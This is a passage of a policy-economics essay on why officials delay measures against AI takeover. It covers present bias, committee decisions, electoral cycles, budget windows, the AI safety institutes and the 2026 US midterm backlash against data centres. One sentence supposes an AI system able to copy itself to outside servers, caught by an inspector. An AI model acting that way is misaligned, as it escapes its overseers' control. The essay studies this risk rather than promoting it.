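In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, utility now counts in full, and utility *t* years later is multiplied by β and by δ to the power *t*. If β is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. If β is 0.7, all future utility loses 30 per cent of its weight, on top of any exponential discounting. Phelps and Pollak used the formula in 1968, Laibson applied it to individual saving in 1997, and O'Donoghue and Rabin used it in 1999 to explain procrastination.

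### Why the official keeps postponing

Suppose a measure costs an official 10 now and prevents later harm worth 13. Her β is 0.7 and her δ is 1, so she discounts all future costs and benefits equally, however distant they are. Acting today is worth −10 + 0.7 × 13 = −0.9 to her, so she decides against it. Planning to act next year is worth 0.7 × (−10 + 13) = +2.1, because β shrinks the cost as well as the benefit when both are in the future. She therefore sincerely intends to act next year. When next year comes, the cost is immediate, acting is again worth −0.9, and she postpones it again.

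The same thing happens with any measure that costs 10 and averts harm worth between 10 and about 14.3. If a measure averts less than that, she would not even plan it. If it averts more, acting today is better than never acting, though she may still slightly prefer next year if she thinks waiting does no harm. Present bias therefore mostly threatens measures that are only moderately worthwhile. An official who took the loss from a takeover seriously, even at a low probability, would probably value preventing one well above that range.

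How she handles her bias depends on whether she knows she has it. Economists call her naive if she believes that next year she will act as she now intends. A naive official can put the same bill in her plans five years running and be surprised each time when she puts it off. A sophisticated official foresees that she will feel the same reluctance next year. Acting today is still worth −0.9 to her, but she knows she won't follow through later unless something holds her to it.

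A sophisticated official therefore has a reason to want a binding commitment, while a naive one would see no need for it. The sophisticated official can vote today for a law that imposes the cost next year without a further decision, and this is worth +2.1 to her now. But next year she will want to repeal it. A saver can lock money in an account that she can't open until she is sixty, but a parliament can usually undo what it has done. Political commitments work only if undoing them is more trouble than leaving them alone, as when a treaty requires notice of withdrawal or a regulator collects its own fees.

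### Impatience, doubt and abstraction can look the same

An observer who sees only that the official did nothing today cannot tell whether present bias was the cause. The next table shows three officials who all value acting today at −0.9, for different reasons. The impatient official has a δ of 0.7 and expects the benefit a year after she acts. The doubtful official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the harm would occur.

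| Official | Acting today | Planning to act next year |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | −10 + 0.7 × 13 = −0.9 | 0.7 × (−10 + 13) = +2.1 |
| Steadily impatient | −10 + 0.7 × 13 = −0.9 | 0.7 × (−10 + 0.7 × 13) = −0.63 |
| Doubtful | −10 + 0.7 × 13 = −0.9 | −10 + 0.7 × 13 = −0.9 |

Only the present-biased official intends to act later. The impatient and doubtful officials don't want the measure this year or next, so a commitment device wouldn't help them. Persuading the doubtful official would take better evidence that the harm is coming. A legislator who says every year that rules on loss of control will be in the next bill behaves like the present-biased official, while one who says the rules aren't needed behaves like the impatient or the doubtful one. The first legislator might also never have intended to write the bill, which can't be identified from a discounting formula.

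Doubt may well be the most common of the three, at least among voters. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, ran an experiment on how the timing of a policy's benefits affects public support for it. People gave delayed benefits less weight, but largely because they were unsure whether the policy would work in the long run and whether later politicians would stick to it. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience mattered much. Officials have the same reasons to doubt a law to prevent AI takeover, since they know how often their successors rewrite laws.

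Construal level is harder to separate from present bias, because both can lead an official to plan to act and then fail to. Construal-level theory predicts that she will judge next year's bill by its aim and today's by its practicality, so her support can fade because she pictures the bill differently as it gets closer. Under present bias, it fades because she gives extra weight to the present. One way to tell the two apart would be to go through next year's practical problems with her now, such as industry objections and a lack of inspectors. Her enthusiasm for next year's plan should fall if she had not thought of them, but if she is present-biased, she can picture them all and still think next year is a good time to deal with them.

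### Harms two and twenty years away

The formula multiplies everything after the present by the same β. If δ is 1 and the harms are equally large and equally likely, preventing a wave of voice fraud in two years and preventing a takeover in twenty are both worth 0.7 × 13 today, and acting on either is worth −0.9. Present bias can therefore explain why officials put off prevention in general, but not why they would put off preventing takeover more than preventing misuse.

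Steady impatience alone can lead an official to prevent the fraud but not the takeover. For an official with no present bias (β = 1) and a δ of 0.97, preventing the fraud is worth −10 + 12.2 = +2.2 today, and preventing the takeover is worth −10 + 7.1 = −2.9. If officials neglect takeover because it is further away in time, the relevant parameter is δ, which is missing from claim 5.

β favours misuse only where preventing it pays off almost at once. If the benefit of 13 arrives as soon as the official pays the 10, she doesn't discount it at all, and acting today is worth +3. The rule that platforms must take down fake intimate images within 48 hours is close to this case, because a victim can get relief the same week. But an official who strengthens the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to stop someone making a pathogen with AI's help, may wait a decade for any benefit, and she might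 never know that she had prevented anything. If present bias were what separated misuse from takeover, officials would neglect AI-assisted pandemics too, and they don't.

One objection is that the result depends on the formula. In other versions of present bias, the weight on the future falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, instead of dropping once between now and later. If an official divides every later benefit by 1 + 0.2*t*, where *t* is the number of years, harm in two years counts at 71 per cent of its full weight and harm in twenty at 20 per cent. She does favour preventing the nearer harm, but because she gives less weight to twenty years than to two, and she would do the same if neither harm were near the present. The discounting of long delays is still what lowers the priority of preventing takeover.

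### How large the bias is

The example's value of 0.7 is much more extreme than the average in experiments. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that all used the same method. In these experiments, people divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for the later date earns interest. Some choices are between today and a date some weeks off, and others are between two future dates the same number of weeks apart. Someone who takes more money at the earlier date when that date is today is present-biased. In another version, people choose how much tedious work to leave for later.

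About 77 per cent of the estimates of β were below 1, which indicates present bias, and the best overall estimate was about 0.95. For money, β was close to 1, meaning little or no bias, while for effort it was between 0.88 and 0.91. Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers had reported present bias somewhat more readily than its absence. Correcting for this raised the estimates for effort slightly, to between 0.90 and 0.93. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), the correction also narrows the gap between money and other rewards.

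How much present bias a study finds depends a great deal on what counts as "now". *How Soon is Now?*, a study of 494 people in Kenya, raises the possibility that many experiments with money found no present bias because even the earliest payment came after a short delay. Researchers had added the delay so that early and late payments would be equally easy to collect. Imai and colleagues' comparison across studies fits this. Their estimates of β were 0.03 to 0.05 lower, meaning stronger present bias, when people received the "immediate" money before leaving the session than when it came later the same day. They also describe an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours made present bias much weaker.

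If "now" lasts only a few hours, few effects of an official's decisions happen now. When she backs a bill on AI safety, the money comes out of a future budget and companies start to comply a year or two later, so β applies to these costs as much as to the benefits and cancels out. She does immediately feel the work and unpleasantness of reading a long draft, meeting angry executives and asking the finance ministry for a favour. The experiments on effort are the closest parallel, though their tasks lasted minutes and had no political consequences. Present bias in this sense would better explain why a minister moves a difficult meeting to next month than why she refuses to pay for inspectors.

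Even a small bias can cause long delays. With a β of 0.9, the official in the example is willing to act today, because doing so is worth −10 + 11.7 = +1.7. But acting next year is worth 0.9 × 3 = +2.7, so a naive official will prefer to wait every year if she thinks waiting does no harm. She will act once she expects a year's delay to allow harm worth more than about 1.1.

Present bias could indirectly lead officials to put misuse ahead of takeover. Voice fraud happens every week, and an official who delays a law against it can see the resulting harm in police reports. If she thinks a takeover is decades away, she may assume that one more year makes no difference. A present-bias factor of 0.9 is then enough to keep her waiting, at least until shorter capability timelines make waiting look more harmful. An unbiased official might also wait, because she expects to understand the problem better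 next year. To show that bias caused the delay, someone would have to know that she had planned to act this year and had learned nothing since that justified waiting.

### Committees of consistent people

Officials mostly decide in groups, and a group can be present-biased even when none of its members is. Economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a general version of this. When people who discount the future at different but steady rates choose together, the group's choices will be inconsistent over time unless one member dictates the result or the method of combining preferences sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less than another. In their laboratory experiments, most people who chose on behalf of others with different degrees of patience showed present bias.

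Two ministers with equal say are enough to produce the effect. One doesn't discount the future (δ = 1), and the other is very impatient (δ = 0.6). They are considering a measure that costs 10 and averts harm worth 12 a year later. The patient minister always values it at +2. The impatient one values it at −10 + 0.6 × 12 = −2.8 today, so the average is −0.4 and they turn it down. They then consider doing it next year instead. The impatient minister discounts both the cost and the benefit by another year and values the measure at 0.6 × −2.8 = −1.68. The average is now +0.16, so they agree to act next year. When next year comes, the impatient minister again values the measure at −2.8, and they turn it down again, though neither has changed his or her mind.

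A field experiment in Pakistan suggests that this happens in practice. IGC (2024), a policy brief from a centre that funds research on economic growth, describes how 425 female community health workers divided up tasks over three weeks, both individually and in randomly formed groups. The groups were more present-biased and less consistent than the individuals. The member with the strongest present bias had the most influence on how biased her group was, and differences between members in discount rates and bargaining power accounted for much of the rest. So part of the groups' bias probably came from the influence of their most present-biased member rather than from averaging members' preferences.

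Cabinet ministers differ far more in patience and power than a group of health workers with similar jobs, which suggests that a cabinet might be more biased still. But cabinets also have agendas, minutes and officials whose job is to remind ministers of what they agreed. Like β, the committee effect does little to separate takeover from other future harms. The two ministers together give harm in two years 68 per cent of the weight of harm now, and harm in twenty years 50 per cent, because the impatient minister gives harm that distant almost no weight, leaving only the patient minister's.

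### What politicians choose

Politicians may discount the future differently from students and health workers. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same decision tasks to serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to members of the public. In the task on time discounting, a government could build a community centre in six months with a guaranteed $10 million or wait two years for a larger sum. The researchers raised the larger sum in steps from $11 million to $25 million to see when people would choose to wait.

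On average, MPs in the study were about as impatient as the people they represent, although the published abstract says that politicians have "distinct future time discounting preferences". According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, MPs first agreed to wait at $14.31 million on average and citizens at $14.63 million, a difference well within the margin of error. A prompt about a coming election made no statistically significant difference. Among MPs, Israelis required the most to wait, $16.64 million, and Canadians the least, $13.81 million. These averages exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, about half of the citizens and three in ten MPs.

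The experiment did not measure present bias, because both options, a centre in six months and a centre in two years, lay in the future. The present-bias factor β therefore multiplies both and cancels. The MPs' answers reflect how much they discount one future date against another. Someone who wants $14.31 million to wait a further eighteen months is asking for a return of about 27 per cent a year. At that rate, harm in two years counts 62 per cent as much as the same harm today, and harm in twenty years counts less than 1 per cent as much, which would be more than enough to explain why officials neglect takeover.

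That rate is probably much too steep. MPs who chose to wait were also giving up eighteen months' use of the centre, and some may not have believed in the larger sum even though the question called it guaranteed. The amounts also rose in wide steps, from $12 million to $14 million to $17 million, so an MP who would have waited for $12.5 million was counted as wanting $14 million. And people may not apply the same rate to a community centre over eighteen months as to their country's survival over twenty years. The result at least suggests that elected politicians are not especially patient, so δ may explain some of the delay that β can't.

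Politicians' impatience about their own projects may not carry over to decisions they make for other people. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians’ Social Welfare Criteria*, invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to an experiment, and 423 took part. Each legislator decided which payment plans a citizen could choose from. Every plan had two payments six months apart, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. The first payment came immediately in one version and a month later in the other.

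The legislators removed about as many impatient plans when the first payment was immediate as when nobody could be paid for a month, and more than half removed some even with the delay. If they had thought that immediate cash tempts people into mistakes, they would have removed more in the immediate version. They seem to have wanted citizens to be patient in general. Patience is easy with someone else's money, but prevention also involves other people's money and other people's harm, so the legislators' choices for citizens may be the better guide to how they would weigh prevention if the decision had no political consequences for them.

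In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) used a harder choice, in which constituents would feel the costs immediately. They asked over 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada about a crumbling bridge. Plan A was a quick repair that would last ten years. Plan B was a new bridge that would last at least sixty years, but would take five years to build and force drivers to detour. The 2020 description mentioned the extra congestion only briefly. The 2021 and 2022 descriptions emphasized residents' frustration and shortened the quick repair from four months to ten weeks.

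Politicians' choices changed with this short-run disruption. That alone is not evidence of present bias, since anyone would like a bridge less if it caused more disruption. But the change came mostly from politicians who thought voters were impatient, which is more informative. Those who thought voters cared about the long term were significantly more willing to choose the new bridge and responded less to the description of the traffic jams. Of the politicians, 48 per cent thought voters focused on the short term, 35 per cent thought they focused on the long term, and 17 per cent put themselves in the middle. The time left until the next election made no detectable difference.

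Many of these local politicians were probably anticipating voters' impatience rather than acting on their own. The difference matters for AI policy because an official who is personally patient but expects voters to punish her won't be helped by a device that commits her to her own plans. She might be helped by evidence that voters would accept the cost. However, the beliefs and the choices are only correlated, and a politician who prefers the quick repair may find it convenient to believe that voters do too. The researchers also didn't offer the same choice for both this year and next year, which they would have needed to do to measure a politician's own β.

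Reluctance to pay now can also come from a dislike of losses. Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, surveyed 3,925 members of Swedish local councils and varied how the council would pay for environmentally friendly investments. Councillors were less willing to support an investment if it meant a loss, such as a tax rise or a cut elsewhere, than if it meant giving up an equivalent gain, for instance by spending a surplus. Present bias cannot explain that difference, because the cost comes at the same time either way. If national officials react as these councillors did, a minister has a better chance of getting money for AI inspectors when the budget is growing than when she has to cut something else to pay for them.

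## Electoral and budget cycles

Even a patient official may leave a distant harm to her successors, because she needs votes to keep her job and voters judge her by what they have noticed by election day. Claim 6 is that this shortens officials' horizons, however patient they are. The electoral time horizon is the period within which results can help or hurt an official at the next election. For a member of the US House of Representatives, it is never longer than two years.

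### Costs before the vote, benefits after it

Suppose again that a measure costs 10 and averts harm worth 13. This official has no present bias and doesn't discount the future, so she thinks the country gains 3. The cost falls a year before the election and the benefit comes three years after it, so by polling day voters have paid 10 and received nothing. If she gives the country's gain a weight of 1 and the net gain voters have noticed by polling day a weight of *e*, the measure is worth 3 − 10*e* to her, and she turns it down if *e* is more than 0.3.

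With a rule that makes platforms remove fake intimate images within 48 hours, by contrast, voters notice both the benefit and the cost before the election. An equally valuable rule of this kind is therefore worth 3 + 3*e* to her, and she supports it however badly she wants to win.

Like present bias, electoral horizons cannot explain why officials neglect takeover in particular. An official has as little to gain at the next election from preventing harm three years after it as from preventing harm thirty years after it. Elections give officials a reason to act on misuse only if voters will notice the result within the term, which is unlikely for measures against biological weapons.

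Voters may also never notice a disaster that did not happen. Suppose an inspector finds that an AI system can copy itself to outside servers, and the company fixes the fault. Reporters have no event to cover, and the official who funded the inspection cannot prove that anything bad would have followed. A longer term of office would help her get credit for delayed benefits, which are all that claim 6 covers, but not for benefits voters cannot see.

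The idea that elections distort the timing of economic policy goes back to the economist William Nordhaus's 1975 model of the political business cycle. A government can lower unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy, but higher inflation follows once workers and firms come to expect it. Voters remember recent conditions better than old ones, so a government that wants to win puts up with unemployment early in its term, stimulates the economy as the vote approaches, and leaves the inflation until afterwards. In the model, voters' fading memories and the election date are enough to produce this cycle, even if nobody is impatient.

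The same reasoning predicts that officials will impose the burdens of prevention soon after an election, so that voters have the most time to forget them before the next one. The evidence for such cycles is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found in 2005 that governments run larger deficits before elections mainly in new democracies. In older democracies such as Britain and the United States, voters may be too used to the tactic for it to work.

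### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Claim 6 depends on voters not rewarding prevention, and the best-known evidence on this comes from American floods, storms and droughts. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county over the three years before each vote. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected all counties in the same year, such as the national economy.

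The government spent far more on relief than on preparedness, and the gap grew. The table gives spending per person over the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out the grants, mostly related to terrorism, that fire departments received after the attacks of September 2001.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
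| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Preparedness spending nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent rise in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so about $6.7 million of extra spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Because projects such as levees last for years, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for wear and for what the money could have earned elsewhere. This is an average over the projects the government chose, so if it had already picked the most urgent ones, the next project would save less.

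Voters rewarded spending on relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Presidents seem to have understood this. Counties that had supported the president's party at the previous election got more relief, about 1.8 per cent more for each percentage point of the party's vote, but no more preparedness spending.

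Despite titling their paper *Myopic Voters*, Healy and Malhotra doubt that shortsightedness explains their results. Relief paid in the year before the election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, but it should have won more if voters cared mainly about the latest benefits. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president could easily have claimed credit for them. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones.

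Relief paid directly to people won votes, while relief spent on shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won none. Voters may simply like receiving money. These tests do not establish whether people fail to reward prevention because they cannot see what it prevented, and Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage with which to check.

If direct payment explains what voters reward, it distinguishes between some AI harms in a way that their timing does not. Victims of voice fraud can get their money back, and since October 2024 Britain has required banks to refund most people tricked into making bank transfers. Officials can expect thanks for this relief. Protection from an AI takeover goes to everyone at once, and nobody receives a payment. But the same is true of protection from an AI-assisted pandemic, and even of fraud prevention, so voters who reward direct payments would encourage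 officials to compensate victims of misuse more than to prevent it.

Floods also recur, so a town can compare the years before and after it built a levee, yet voters still didn't reward the spending. With AI takeover, there would be no series of events to learn from, so the electoral reward for preventing it is probably even smaller.

### Impatience or broken promises

Officials who want voters to accept a cost now need to know why voters resist it. Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans mostly doubted that delayed benefits would come. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes how they separated this doubt from impatience. They asked people about a reform of Social Security, the US public pension system, that would raise taxes and trim benefits modestly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some respondents read that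 the system would run short of money in five years without the reform, and others read that it would do so in forty.

Support was nearly 20 per cent higher when the crisis was five years away. The effect of timing was significantly smaller among respondents who were told that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out. Timing mattered only to people with little trust in government, while those who expected politicians to keep their promises cared little whether the benefit came soon or in forty years.

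Many voters who look impatient may therefore be reasonably doubting that later governments will keep earlier commitments. They have seen new governments spend money that old ones had set aside. An official proposing inspections to prevent an AI takeover in the 2040s would have to convince them that five or six later governments will keep the inspectors, and that inspections work, which nobody can yet show. A longer wait gives voters more to doubt, so distance in time still reduces support, but for a different reason than in claim 5.

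In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found Americans more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the revenue for a stated purpose, and more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee it. Jacobs and Matthews also think people trust simple measures more than complicated ones. If so, a ban is easier to sell than a system of audits, even if the audits would do more good.

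Most respondents in this experiment would never have to vote on the reform. A survey question about pensions also concerns a harm that everyone accepts will come, whereas voters can doubt both that an AI takeover will happen and that a proposed remedy would work.

### What longer terms do

If claim 6 is right, officials with longer terms should take on more work whose benefits come late. Voters and parties normally choose who gets a long term, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of term length with differences between the officials. A few legislatures, however, have assigned term lengths by lottery.

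Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied two lotteries that assigned term lengths to Argentine legislators. When the country returned to democracy in 1983, it elected its whole lower house at once, and the deputies then drew lots for terms of two or four years so that half the seats would come up at each later election. The Senate held a similar lottery in 2001, for terms of two, four or six years. In a 2011 article, they report that legislators with longer terms worked harder in both chambers, by measures such as attendance and the number of bills they introduced.

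Classic theories of accountability predict that politicians work harder when they face voters sooner. Dal Bó and Rossi found the opposite, which they explain by treating legislative work as an investment. A deputy who spends a year learning how pensions work can use the knowledge for three more years in a four-year term, but for only one in a two-year term. The researchers also tested whether campaigning distracted short-term legislators, and concluded that it didn't.

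Rocío Titiunik found a similar pattern in the United States. After redistricting every ten years, state senators in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas are assigned by lot to serve two or four years before their next election. In the three states combined, the two-year senators abstained more often, introduced fewer bills, and did not seem to follow their constituents' opinions more closely. They also raised and spent more campaign money.

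These are the best-designed tests of claim 6, because lotteries decided the term lengths. They support the general idea that a nearby election discourages work that takes a long time to show results. But they count bills and attendance, which doesn't measure how important the work was. Neither study shows that longer terms lead to more laws against distant dangers. In most of these lotteries, the terms also differed by only two years, which is short compared with the decades that many people expect before a takeover. Sheffer and colleagues found no detectable effect of the time left until the next election on Canadian local politicians' answers about a bridge.

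### Yearly budgets, the ten-year window and the AI institutes

Civil servants don't face voters, but they depend on budgets, which have their own time horizons. The US Congress decides each year how much most federal agencies may spend in the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. It often misses that deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's level and usually stops them from starting anything new. An agency that wants to hire AI researchers for a five-year project therefore cannot promise to pay them after the first year.

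For laws that change taxes or create lasting entitlements, Congress looks further ahead. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, usually does so over ten years, and the rules that restrain deficits rely on those estimates. If a programme cost $1 billion a year and saved the government $50 billion in its fifteenth year, the estimate would include $10 billion of costs and none of the saving. The office also counts only effects on the federal budget, so its estimates include little of the money that a law saves fraud victims, even if the benefit comes next month. The ten-year window gives Congress a reason to undervalue nearly every kind of prevention, and it is longer than many forecasts of the time until advanced AI arrives.

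In Britain, the Treasury sets each ministry's budget for several years at a time through spending reviews. The June 2025 review set day-to-day spending up to March 2029 and investment up to March 2030, and the next review is due in 2027. The next general election must be held by August 2029, a few months after the day-to-day spending plans end. British officials can plan further ahead than their American counterparts, but hardly beyond the government's term.

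In April 2023 Britain's Conservative government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour won the July 2024 election, kept the institute and renamed it. By 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year. The funding continued under a new governing party, which is some evidence against the fear that new governments will drop their predecessors' commitments.

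The American institute had a harder time. In March 2024, five months into the fiscal year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for it. President Biden's budget for the following year asked for about $50 million more for the institute and related work on AI. Congress never passed a regular spending bill for that year. In March 2025 it extended roughly the old levels until September, so the larger budget failed without anyone having to vote against it. By then a new president was in office, and his commerce secretary soon gave the institute its new name and tasks.

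These sums are tiny. Ten million dollars is about three cents for each American, and £66 million is about a pound for each person in Britain. No voter would notice the cost before an election, so *e* in the earlier example makes no difference here. Fear of losing votes cannot explain why the American institute got so little. A crowded yearly timetable and a lack of lawmakers who cared enough to push for more money seem more likely reasons. Officials might lose an election over investment or jobs lost by slowing down the companies, but a testing institute causes almost no such losses.

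### What voters said in November 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are hard to reconcile with claim 6. AI had become an election issue, and lawmakers called for a ban on superintelligence both before and after the vote. If elections only shortened officials' time horizons, neither should have happened.

Industry money helped make AI visible. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), industry-backed groups had spent a year raising hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate. One of them, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million and joined nearly 30 races by June. Candidates who wanted safety regulation still did reasonably well in that month's primaries.

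Democrats went on to win both houses of Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, broke down these figures by party. The subject ranked very low in other polls, several of which the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that prefers light regulation, collected. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) lists the issues that came first.

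| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (NBC exit poll) | 56% of voters; 65% of Democrats, 39% of Republicans |
| Would oppose a new data centre in their community (NBC exit poll) | 76% |
| AI will hurt society (state exit polls) | Ohio 58%, Texas 56%, Mississippi 55% |
| AI and data centres as the most important issue in the vote for Congress (*New York Times* and Siena, October) | Under 1% |
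| Rank of AI and data centres among eleven issues (Gallup) | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Most important issue facing the country (AP) | Economy about 4 in 10, state of democracy about 3 in 10 |

Both sets of answers can be true. Someone may count AI as one of five major reasons for her vote and still put the price of groceries first. People leaving a polling station may also agree that almost anything on a list was a major factor. The ranking matters more to an official deciding what will win votes, because an issue that comes first for under 1 per cent of voters will rarely change votes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues for strong AI laws, but even he places AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash.

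CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, since most opponents voted for them. This is weak evidence that the issue changed how people voted. Three-quarters of voters opposed a local data centre and Democrats won by a landslide, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had no effect. Most Republicans were also opposed but still voted Republican.

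None of the reported questions was about AI systems escaping control. The closest was whether AI will hurt society, and a voter who expects to lose her job to a chatbot would answer yes. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of superintelligence rather than their electricity bills.

### The local votes on data centres

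The local ballots are better evidence of voters' views, because voters had to decide on a specific rule. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, though trackers disagree slightly about the total, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio had about half of the measures, and the towns of Urbana and Hubbard approved bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote.

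Many of these votes fell short of bans, although some headlines called them all bans. A common rule in the Midwest capped a facility's electricity demand at 25 megawatts. Other measures applied for 180 days or gave residents a say in large projects. National Law Review lists power, scale, community input, incentives and the pace of approvals as the issues voters weighed. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people he met on doorsteps almost always raised utility bills and data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash to higher bills, noise and other local effects, as well as to AI in general.

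Some of the anger was probably about AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both voters' fear of being replaced by AI and the price of energy. Nazzaro and Frazin add that data centres are among the few tangible signs of AI development. Residents who dislike where AI is going can't vote on that directly, but they can vote against a nearby data centre. This fits the idea that people act on what they can picture, though it fits equally well with the idea that they act on what they have to pay for.

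The votes also avoid both problems that prevention usually has with voters. The benefit is visible almost at once, because the data centre is not built, and voters need not trust a later government for long. In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Jacobs and Matthews would expect people to like such a rule, because it is simple and politicians cannot quietly drop it.

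Local limits on data centres are a poor way to prevent an AI takeover. They could in principle slow the development of the most powerful AI, since training it takes enormous amounts of electricity, but a company can train the same model in Texas or Malaysia as in Ohio. Analysts in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect that projects might move to other states.

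### Did the election delay action or hasten it?

The election plainly hastened action on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in the election year he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin describe him as one of an increasing number of Republicans who changed position as the backlash grew. He lost to an opponent who called it a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line stances against data centres in their platforms. The White House also reacted before the vote by asking technology companies and utilities to sign a pledge to protect other customers from higher bills.

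More than half of the local measures came from citizens' initiatives rather than from officials, according to Mother Jones. An official who sees a petition gathering signatures has a strong reason to act before the vote, however heavily she discounts the future. Elections can therefore lead officials to act sooner on a problem that voters already feel.

The approaching election also held back some action on the safety of advanced AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats signalled strong opposition to a federal AI bill known as GAAIA because they were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical too, so the bill might have failed in any year. The Democrats expected voters to credit Republicans for a signed law, whereas claim 6 describes officials avoiding a cost that voters would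 see before the benefit. An election can therefore delay even a popular measure that would work immediately.

Calls to ban superintelligence began before the election. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." He evidently saw the election as a chance to raise the subject.

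The bill is unusually concrete about takeover. Unlike most official texts on loss of control, it specifies who must do what, and to prevent which harm. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop companies from training or modifying advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust every year. It would ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

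Sanders, its chief Senate sponsor, has an unusually long electoral horizon. He won re-election in 2024 for a term that runs until January 2031, and at 85 he may not stand again. But some representatives, who face voters every two years, also support the ban. On 4 November, the day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the Democrats' day-one agenda should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Casar replied "Yes!" the next day.

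The election gave these lawmakers more power, since their party will control the committees that had received the bills, but they cannot cite it as a vote on superintelligence. People voted over utility bills, noise, water and land, and to some extent out of a general dislike of AI, while most of them cared more about the economy. Politicians can still make use of such an ambiguous result. According to the Cato Institute, Sanders and others cited the local rejections as a reason for a national ban on data centres, though few of the local measures resembled one. Because the question combined AI and data centres, anyone can cite the 56 per cent as support for their own position.

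Most of the newly elected members MeriTalk quotes support measures short of a ban. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, supports an independent agency for advanced AI with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Manny Rutinel, elected to the House from Colorado, wants companies to report serious safety incidents and undergo independent reviews before major releases. Requirements like these would help against both misuse and takeover, and officials can defend them to voters without mentioning either risk.

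A pause or a ban would still need more votes than the election supplied. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and President Trump has said he is entirely in favour of what he calls "Super Intelligence". A bill that hasn't passed lapses when a Congress ends. Sanders intends to revive his when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

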